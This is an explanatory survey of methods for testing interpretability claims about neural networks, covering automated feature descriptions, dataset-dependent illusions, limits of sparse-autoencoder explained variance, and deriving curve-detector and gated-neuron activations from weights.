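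Sentences generated as examples of a concept have the opposite weakness, because they will not include every kind of example. This makes the labels incomplete, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations of this type favour descriptions that are too narrow. Huang and colleagues avoided this by adding the corpus search.

Researchers still test descriptions on samples of top and random activations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gave a GPT-4o judge each description with 10 of the feature's top activations and 15 random ones, and mean sensitivity and specificity were at least 88 per cent. These figures show that the judge could separate strong activations from arbitrary text, but they don't show how the features behave on near misses.

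*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests descriptions of features using wrong answers drawn from other features. A model given one feature's activating texts picked the right description out of ten 79.9 per cent of the time (chance is 10 per cent). Given a description and ten texts, it identified the five that activate the feature with 85.4 per cent accuracy (chance is 50 per cent). These tests are harder than rejecting random text if the other features are similar to the one described, but not much harder if they are unrelated.

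### The same unit on different datasets

A description that fits a unit's activations on one dataset can fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and reported events. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling objects from a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who checked only one of these datasets could have been confident in a description that did not fit the other two.

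Annotators who did not know how the sentences had been selected found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists of a neuron's ten most activating sentences, but in only 14 per cent of lists of random sentences. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the same space showed patterns 82 per cent of the time, so the neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them. This is less surprising given that these "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, not activations inside an MLP.

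Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of the activation space, so the furthest points in a given direction come from different kinds of text. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together within a region, so the ten furthest points tend to have something in common even if the direction has no meaning elsewhere. Third, people are good at finding patterns, though to varying degrees, and one annotator reported patterns about three times as often as another.

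For about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose within a single dataset, but this held across all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing a description on several datasets. A unit that fits its description on only one dataset may still be useful there, but the description should name that dataset.

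### Weak activations and missed cases

A list of top activations leaves out most of a unit's range. Bricken and colleagues examined the wider range for a feature that they describe as active on Arabic script. They chose it partly because a computer can recognise the script from its characters, so they could label 40 million tokens without human or model judgement. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens and 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The latter share varied with the strength of activation, from 25 per cent when the feature was barely active to 98 per cent when its activation exceeded 5.

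One unit's strongest examples were almost all Arabic, so looking only at those would have hidden its weaker responses to other text. To avoid this, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Many neurons that seem to respond to one thing at the top of their range respond to several lower down. In their one-layer model, larger activations have a larger effect on the output, which is a reason to weight errors by activation after measuring them across the whole range.

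The Arabic feature's correlation with its label was 0.74, partly because the feature was inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. A flawed label can also lower the correlation. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38, which Bricken and colleagues attribute mostly to a label so broad that it also covered hexadecimal numbers. When the DNA feature and its label disagreed, the feature was usually correct, because the label did not allow for spaces in DNA sequences.

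Sensitivity is harder to measure for vague concepts, because someone has to identify the concept in text where the unit is inactive. In a 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each of several concepts was to 160,000 text snippets. They then checked three Claude 3 Sonnet features that they had previously associated with brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. These features were mostly inactive even on highly relevant snippets. Other features, each covering part of the topic, were often active instead.

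Such a result could mean that the feature is patchy or that the description is too broad. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these possibilities by testing features without using a description. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated it, had the model write 10 similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Most of the 2,061 features they tested in a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B did well. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

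The new texts seem to have been fair examples. Human raters judged 79 per cent of those that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated it. However, Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped activating when their own examples were truncated, which probably removed some of the worst cases. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger.

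These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Tian and colleagues looked for texts that closely resembled a feature's known examples, whereas Anthropic looked for a whole topic. A feature may be reliable on a narrow pattern and still miss most of the topic in its label.

### Evaluations from 2026

Language models now write most descriptions and also score them. In a detection test, the scoring model receives a description and a set of texts, and predicts which texts activate the unit. In a fuzzing test, it receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description.

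van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, investigated how far such scores depend on arbitrary choices. They varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording, and they measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean all of it, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. With a new random draw from the same corpus, simulation scores came out slightly below zero for both language models they studied, and detection scores at 0.18 and 0.07. Rewording the descriptions did little harm to either kind of score, with values from 0.82 to 0.93. Fuzzing was poor under every change.

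This instability doesn't show in the averages. In one model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Some dependence on the corpus is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain differences between draws from the same corpus. Anyone who selects a feature for its high score should score it again on fresh examples. Van der Ben and colleagues measured only consistency, so even a stable score might be measuring the wrong thing.

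A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software that built the tests marked more tokens in the non-activating texts (3.6 on average) than in the activating ones (1.9). A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number that non-activating texts received, was 96.9 per cent accurate, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that had read the descriptions averaged 83.8 per cent.

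OpenAI's data for the GPT-2 XL neurons have a similar problem. For each of 400 neurons, the file lists the five top texts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for all others gives a mean correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulation. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not use it. But evidently one can get a respectable correlation on such a sample just by separating the top texts from the random ones, without knowing which tokens activate the neuron.

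The judges may not have used these clues. When Chen redrew the marks so that both kinds of text had the same pattern, the counting rule fell to chance, while the accuracy of one language-model judge hardly changed. Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. But the clues do make the level of a score harder to interpret. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best that a rule can do without the description. It also helps to run a shuffled control, in which the judge reads another feature's description. On texts cut at random positions, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the activations when it read the right description, and 0.013 when it read another feature's.

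Chen also describes two 2026 studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers, or given random feature directions, scored close to ordinary ones. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text. A description can therefore be quite accurate about when such a unit is active without identifying anything the network learned in training.

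### What a passing score supports

When a description passes, the researcher can predict the unit's activity on inputs that resemble those tested in kind of text, sampling method and range of activations. For example, in text resembling the training data, a token on which the Arabic feature's activation is above 5 is almost certainly Arabic script, but the feature may not be active on a given Arabic word. A description checked only on top-activating and random texts supports a weaker prediction. The unit's strongest activations will probably fit the description, but other texts that fit it may not activate the unit.

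A description that predicts a unit's activations is enough for filtering texts from a similar source, but it doesn't explain how the network produces the activation or what it does with it. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released the neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, which it said were "simply describing a correlation" and might do very poorly on unfamiliar text. Its example is a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and "active on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

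## What explained variance does and does not establish

A learned feature deserves a description only if the sparse autoencoder has captured something about the network, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare it with. Researchers therefore usually start by checking how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. The standard score is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

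As before, x is an activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's approximation of it. The average activation vector is x̄, and E is an average over inputs. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting x̄. The subtracted fraction is the fraction of variance unexplained, the share of the variation the SAE misses.

The same formula applies to a single unit. In the 1,000 texts used earlier to test the conjunction unit, the false description "detects x₁" predicts 0.5 instead of 0 on one text and the correct activation on the other 999. Its mean squared error is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025, and the variance of the activation is 0.0225, so it explains 98.9 per cent of the variance.

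Explained variance became the usual score partly because it needs no labels and no language model as judge, and SAE training already minimises the squared error. There is also an argument for it, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe and test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The argument is that an SAE can use only a few features on each input, and so few features should be unable to reconstruct the activation if their directions were wrong. A good reconstruction therefore suggests that the directions are right.

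### A rare part that barely affects the score

Suppose an activation is the sum of two independent parts. The common part has size 1 and is present on half of inputs, and the rare part has size 3 and is present on one input in 1,000. A part of size s that is present with probability p has variance p(1 − p)s², which gives 0.25 for the common part and about 0.009 for the rare one. An account of the common part alone therefore explains 0.25/0.259, or about 96.5 per cent, of the variance.

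On every input containing the rare part, this account is wrong by 3, although the largest value it predicts is 1. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 2), where a is this activation. The later neuron is active only when the rare part is present, because a is then 3 or 4. Someone relying on the account would conclude that the later neuron is never active.

### Synthetic data with known features

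Korznikov and colleagues tested the argument on artificial activations whose features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so that every SAE had the right size and the right sparsity:

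- TopK keeps the 20 largest activations on each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must also rebuild the activation on their own.

A true feature counted as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

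When all the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3 of them, while TopK found 99.9 per cent. When the frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in language models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7–9 per cent.

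In the second test, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, as the two-part example would suggest. Feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8 per cent of features contribute a little over half of the variance. An SAE can find those features and approximate part of the remaining variance with directions that match no true feature.

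All the features in the first test were equally common, so frequency cannot explain the failures there. Korznikov and colleagues cite older mathematical work on sparse dictionaries, in which a good reconstruction identifies the true dictionary only under certain conditions. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different dictionaries can evidently approximate the same activations moderately well.

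Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more elaborate test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and others could occur only if a more general feature was present. One design, the matching pursuit SAE, picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. With fewer dimensions, and so more interference between features, its explained variance rose and its recovery fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it was using the interference to fit the activations. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features best, despite poor explained variance.

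But when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same synthetic data, the rankings by explained variance and by recovery nearly agreed, with TopK first and Matryoshka last on both. The two groups trained their SAEs and measured recovery differently, which may explain their conflicting results for Matryoshka. Higher explained variance goes with better recovery in some comparisons but not in others.

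A similar gap appears in a network that processes text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of 8 known vectors. An SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity rebuilt one MLP's output with a normalised error of only 0.038. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest SAE direction was 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder. The closest of 8,192 random directions would reach about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but mostly failed to recover the neurons.

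### Partly random SAEs on Gemma and Llama

For ordinary language models, Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how well an SAE scores when training cannot freely change part of it. They compared fully trained SAEs with three controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts the encoder.
- In the frozen encoder, the input weights that determine when each feature is active stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.
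- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The evaluation used three tests besides explained variance. The interpretability test was the detection test described earlier. The probing test picked the single feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it, and measured how accurately that feature classified new texts (chance is 0.5). The causal editing test copied feature values from one name to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris, and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there.

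The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active features per token, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each frozen control has the kind of random starting values that Korznikov and colleagues chose for their main comparison.

| Version | Explained variance, Gemma | Explained variance, Llama | Probing, Gemma | Probing, Llama | Editing, Gemma | Editing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
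| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.805 | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.699 | 0.659 | 0.752 | 0.728 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.426 | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.554 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.424 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.492 |

On interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. The non-activating texts were random, so the test hardly covered near misses.

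Korznikov and colleagues say that the controls "match" fully trained SAEs, which is fair for some of these numbers but too strong for others. Across designs, layers and models, the fully trained SAE had a significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but a significantly higher probing score in only 21 and a higher editing score in 20. Explained variance was therefore the best of the three scores for detecting that training had done something. The gaps also look larger when measured by unexplained variance. On Gemma, the soft-frozen decoder leaves 0.215 of the variance unexplained, about 45 per cent more than the 0.148 left by the fully trained SAE. The frozen decoder leaves nearly three times as much unexplained as the fully trained SAE.

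An SAE with a frozen decoder can explain 57 per cent of the variance on Gemma using untrained directions, so a score of that size is not evidence that an SAE's directions are right.

The soft-frozen decoder is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting directions. But a direction can be useful without matching a feature that closely. For example, adding 0.8 times the random starting direction to 0.6 times a feature at right angles to it gives a direction that satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore have learned a good deal about the features, and its high scores are weaker evidence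 against trained SAEs than they first appear. Tightening the constraint to 0.95 lowered its explained variance to 0.691, but that constraint still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature.

The editing scores for Llama are not very informative, because every version, including the fully trained one, scores close to what an edit that does nothing would get. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first, 1 on the second, and 0.5 overall. For this reason, Shi and colleagues consider Gemma's layer 12 the informative comparison. There, the soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE, but the two frozen controls did clearly worse. They also note that even the frozen controls keep some trained parts.

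### Random networks and features that do not recur

Another test randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. Interpretability scores and explained variance were often close to those for the trained models. The gap in interpretability was wider for the smallest models than for the largest.

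They also ran a trained model on noise, giving every token a fresh random vector in place of its usual starting vector. Explained variance was often far lower, and interpretability was close to chance. So the SAEs on random networks were probably picking up structure that came from the text. If an input is a sparse sum, x = Σ z_j d_j, then multiplying it by any table of weights W gives

Wx = Σ z_j (W d_j)

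This is another sparse sum, with the same coefficients and new directions. The nonlinear steps complicate this, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, a random network with such steps preserved or even strengthened the sparse structure.

The features did differ. In the random networks they tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas in the later layers of the trained networks they responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average scores do not show that SAEs find more in a trained network than in a random one.

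A third reason for caution is that an SAE can reach its final score long before it learns its final features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They measured reconstruction by how well the network still predicted the next token when it ran on the SAE's output. At 25 and 50 million tokens, this score was generally very close to the reference, and even at 5 million the gap was modest. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict one-to-one match in the reference SAE, rising to 29 per cent at 50 million.

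The missing matches show that two SAEs can do about equally well at reconstruction with mostly different features. They do not show which SAE is wrong, because the reference SAE is not a list of true features either. SAEs that differ only in their random starting values can also disagree. The reconstruction score does not measure whether a feature recurs across SAEs, so a claim that a network contains a particular feature requires a separate check for this.

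### What defenders can reply

The TopK result is the best evidence that the failures on synthetic data come from particular SAE designs and training methods rather than from sparse dictionaries in general. With equal frequencies, TopK recovered nearly every feature, so the activations contained enough information to find them, and at least one SAE design could do so. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a similar conclusion from their own data. Every feature there was a direction by construction, so the assumption that features are directions can't explain the SAEs' mistakes. They see this as a reason to keep improving SAEs.

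With varied frequencies, TopK had the same explained variance as three designs that recovered about a fifth as many features, so explained variance alone gave no reason to prefer TopK.

If a partly random SAE scores about as well on Gemma as a trained one, we cannot tell from the scores whether the trained one found Gemma's features. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's advantage as an artefact of their simple synthetic data, because partly random versions of TopK also stayed competitive on Gemma. That does not quite follow, since the trained version may still have found Gemma's features. They describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

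According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the random-network results as valid but thought the method of generating and scoring descriptions partly explained the interpretability scores. This report is second-hand, and the objection would not affect the results on explained variance.

Other tests do distinguish trained networks or SAEs from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess games, where the true state of the board is known. SAE features from the trained network could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for features from a randomly initialised copy. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random directions were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2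 small completes a certain kind of sentence. Both tests use a specific fact about the task that the features ought to capture, whereas explained variance uses no such fact.

### Uses of the score and the baselines it needs

Explained variance puts a limit on how much an account misses on average. If the variance is V and the unexplained fraction is u, the mean squared error is uV. Errors of size e or more can occur on at most uV/e² of the inputs, because otherwise they alone would push the average above uV. In the two-part example, uV is 0.009 and e is 3, so errors of that size can affect at most one input in 1,000, which is exactly how often they occur. The limit is useful for judging an account on typical inputs, but it does little to rule out large errors on rare ones.

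An SAE that explains 10 per cent of the variance may contain a few real features, but it cannot be a good account of the layer's activity as a whole. Explained variance is also steady, so it is useful for noticing that training has gone wrong. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked a standard set of SAE tests during training and found that none distinguished SAEs as clearly and stably as the squared reconstruction error. Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs on the usual single-feature probing test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. If that estimate applies to the SAEs in the table above, the probing gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder on Gemma would be too small to establish with one run of each.

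Being steady does not make explained variance a measure of feature recovery, so it needs to be reported with comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three controls on the same data with the same settings, using several random seeds where possible, and interpreting the gap separately for each test. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks. The following list combines these recommendations with the requirements from the two-part example.

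| Report next to the explained variance | Reason |
|---|---|
| Dictionary size and number of active features per input | Increasing either usually raises the score |
| The same SAE design with a frozen decoder, a frozen encoder and a soft-frozen decoder | Shows how much of the score is possible with partly random features |
| The same SAE design trained on a randomised copy of the network | Shows how much of the score comes from the text and the architecture |
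| Results from several training runs | Shows whether the gaps exceed chance variation |
| The score on the inputs that the explanation is about | Shows failures that a large average hides |

The last row can completely change the verdict. In the two-part example, the variance among inputs that contain the rare part is 0.25, because only the common part still varies, and the squared error is always 9. On these inputs, the account that explained 96.5 per cent of the overall variance scores 1 − 9/0.25 = −35, far worse than always predicting the average value for them.

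## Deriving the activation from the unit's inputs and weights

The next claim concerns how a unit's inputs and weights make it active. A neuron's pre-activation, z, is the sum w·x + b, before the nonlinear function is applied. For any one input, a researcher can list the contribution w_j x_j of every upstream unit, and these contributions plus the bias add up exactly to z. But the list explains little if nobody knows what the x_j stand for. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, argues that researchers have to understand the neurons before they can understand the weights between them. The exception is the first layer, whose inputs are pixels.

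A derivation therefore goes as follows:

1. Split the pre-activation into contributions and find the upstream units that supply most of it.
2. Establish what each of those units carries, using the tests of descriptions above.
3. Predict from the weights which inputs should excite or inhibit the unit, including inputs that its verbal description does not mention.
4. Build those inputs and measure the pre-activation.

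A simplified curve detector takes input from five points along a curve. At each point, its weights are 1 for an early detector of short curves in the right orientation and −1 for a detector of the opposite orientation. Its bias is −2.

| Image | From matching detectors | From opposite detectors | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve in the right orientation | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
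| Angle with one arm along the curve | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line touching the curve | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curve bending the opposite way | 0 | −5 | −7 | 0 |

The weights give a reason to expect the unit to respond to angles, which the description "detects curves" does not. The activation is 0 for both the straight line and the opposite curve, but the pre-activations show that the line almost activates the unit, while the opposite curve strongly inhibits it.

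### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The fullest historical case is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of ten curve neurons in InceptionV1, each with its own preferred orientation. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They began by studying what activates the neurons, using several methods that could have given conflicting results.

One method, feature visualisation, starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting images always contained curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Everything in these images is there because it raised the activation, so they are causal evidence, but they cover only the neuron's highest activations.

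For the rest of the range, Cammarata labelled over 800 photographs by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Strong activations went with clear curves, and the most negative pre-activations went with curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. Straight lines gave values near zero, as in the table. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total.

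They attribute the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and noisy images, partly because turning the contributions w_j x_j back into pictures often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. The same technique helped with a worry about clocks, which were common among the strongest examples, by tracing the activation to the curves in the photographs. It is weaker evidence about faint curves, because the pictures show whatever excites the upstream units. Many of those units are line and curve detectors, so the pictures would probably look somewhat curved anyway.

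Rotating a photograph gave a clearer result, with one neuron's activation falling as the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Cammarata and colleagues also drew their own curves, which let them vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii.

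That tolerance left open whether the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation, so a further test used angles. An angle activated a neuron when either arm lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the activation was strongest when the whole angle resembled the curve. Rounding off the corner raised the activation further. We would expect these results from a unit that adds up evidence from points along a curve.

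The weights have the form this account requires. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, so the connection between two kinds of neuron is a small grid with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues examined the 5 × 5 grids connecting early curve detectors to full ones. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or zero. When the orientations differ slightly, the weights are often larger at the end of the curve where the orientations match better. The whole pattern rotates with the full detector's preferred orientation.

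Early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but full curve detectors do not. The negative weights from opposite orientations could explain the difference.

The derivation has gaps. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose purpose they do not know. Their 5 × 5 grids also combine two successive sets of weights and ignore the ReLU between them, so the grids include negative intermediate values that the network would set to zero. Tiny changes in the drawn curves sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, which we would not expect from a unit that adds up evidence along a curve.

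### Writing the weights by hand

Someone who understands how a set of weights detects curves should be able to write new weights that do the same. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this, starting from a blank network. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The design followed the stages they had found in InceptionV1, where edge filters combine into rudimentary lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into full curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but there is far less to explain than that because many of its neurons are rotated copies of one another.

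On drawn curves, the hand-written detectors approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to colour and texture. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explaining artificial intelligence, treats the resemblance as confirmation that the researchers had divided the circuit into its real parts. The resemblance shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect drawn curves. The weight patterns are better evidence of whether InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because networks with different intermediate steps can give the same output, as the two conjunction networks did.

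A stricter test puts the hand-written neurons into the original network. *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite*, a reading list for newcomers to the field, describes the curve work as culminating in such a substitution and calls the work a "gold standard". The result of a substitution is best expressed as the share of lost performance that it restores:

restored share = (P_hand − P_removed) / (P_original − P_removed)

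Here P is the network's performance with the hand-written neurons, with the neurons removed, or in its original state. If these accuracies were 87, 84 and 90 per cent (invented figures), the restored share would be (87 − 84)/(90 − 84), or one half. Reporting only the 87 per cent would make the hand-written neurons look much better than they are, because the network reaches 84 per cent with the neurons removed.

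Even for curve detectors, the single neuron may not be the right thing to explain. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined InceptionV1 using a dictionary in which each entry is a block of several directions. The neurons cover the orientations coarsely and leave gaps. A sparse autoencoder fills most of the gaps but uses a separate feature for each slice of orientation, while a single block covers the full circle of orientations.

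If a layer represents a curve's orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ), then a neuron with preferred orientation φ can be a weighted sum of the two coordinates, because cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ. The ten neurons are then different weighted sums of the same two coordinates. *Structuring Sparsity* also explains why some curve neurons respond equally to orientations 180 degrees apart. They depend on cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which do not change when θ increases by 180 degrees. This account explains why there is a family of curve neurons, without refuting the derivation of any one of them from its weights.

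### The two input directions of a gated neuron

A gated neuron has two lists of input weights, w_gate and w_up, and its activation is

a = σ(g)u, with g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x

A common choice for σ is SiLU, σ(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)), which is close to g when g is large and positive and close to 0 when g is very negative. So when the gate is well open, a ≈ gu, and this product can be rewritten as

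gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²] = ¼[((w_up + w_gate)·x)² − ((w_up − w_gate)·x)²]

The activation is large and positive when x has a large component along w_up + w_gate and little along w_up − w_gate. It is large and negative in the reverse case. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders. Because the gate is open only if g is positive, a negative activation requires a negative u. The inputs that produce it therefore point along w_gate − w_up, the negative of the second encoder.

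Let w_gate be (1, 0) and w_up be (0, 1), so that g and u are simply the two coordinates of x.

| Input x | g | u | σ(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 3.93 | 15.7 |
| (4, −4) | 4 | −4 | 3.93 | −15.7 |
| (−4, −4) | −4 | −4 | −0.07 | 0.3 |

The input (4, 4), which lies along w_up + w_gate, gives a strong positive activation, and (4, −4), which lies along w_gate − w_up, gives a strong negative one. For (−4, −4), the plain product would be 16, but the gate is closed, so the activation is only 0.3. The two directions therefore describe strong activations, but weak ones need the full formula.

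Positive and negative activations push later layers in opposite directions, so a derivation has to explain each separately. Contributions to the activation also don't simply add up. If two earlier parts of the network each add (2, 2) to x, either one alone gives an activation of 3.5, but together they give 15.7, more than twice the sum. A researcher can split g and u exactly into upstream contributions, but any division of a among them is partly a convention.

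The two encoders, w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate, are at right angles when w_up and w_gate have the same length, whatever the angle between w_up and w_gate, because the encoders' dot product is ‖w_up‖² − ‖w_gate‖². Shabalin and Piotrowski find that the encoders are nearly at right angles, but attribute this to w_up and w_gate being nearly at right angles. Equal length also makes w_up + w_gate the direction that raises gu most for an input of a given size. If the lengths differ, scaling both vectors to length 1 before adding them gives that direction.

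### Joining what drives a unit to what it drives

A unit can be strongly active because of the input and still have no effect on the output, or lower it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, neuroscientists and physicists at Stanford, therefore combine both halves in one number. In their terms, which come from research on vision, a unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input and its projective field is its effect on the output. The contribution of a unit with activation a to an output y is, in the simplest version,

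c = a × ∂y/∂a

where ∂y/∂a is the rate at which y changes with a. The conjunction unit from earlier had an activation of 0.5 when both properties were present, and the output was y = x₁ + x₂ − 4a. Its contribution is 0.5 × (−4) = −2, so the unit is active and holds the output down by 2.

One can also trace the contribution of a single input through the unit. For x₁, multiplying x₁, ∂a/∂x₁ and ∂y/∂a gives 1 × 1 × (−4) = −4. The path from x₂ gives another −4. The two paths add up to −8, but the unit's total contribution to y is −2 because the bias of −1.5 contributes (−1.5) × (−4) = 6. A map of input contributions can therefore be misleading if it leaves out the biases.

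The simple version fails when an effect levels off. Suppose y = a − ReLU(a − 1), which rises to 1 and stays there. At a = 3 the rate of change is 0, so the calculated contribution is 3 × 0 = 0, although removing the unit would lower y from 1 to 0. The integrated gradients method averages the rate of change over the path from 0 to 3. The average is 1/3, which gives the correct contribution, 3 × 1/3 = 1.

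In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 photographs. They measured each neuron's contribution to the highest class score and summed the contributions within each channel, which is one kind of neuron repeated across all image positions. Far fewer channels mattered to a given decision than one would expect from the activations. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions also tended to have large negative ones at others, but this link weakened in deeper layers.

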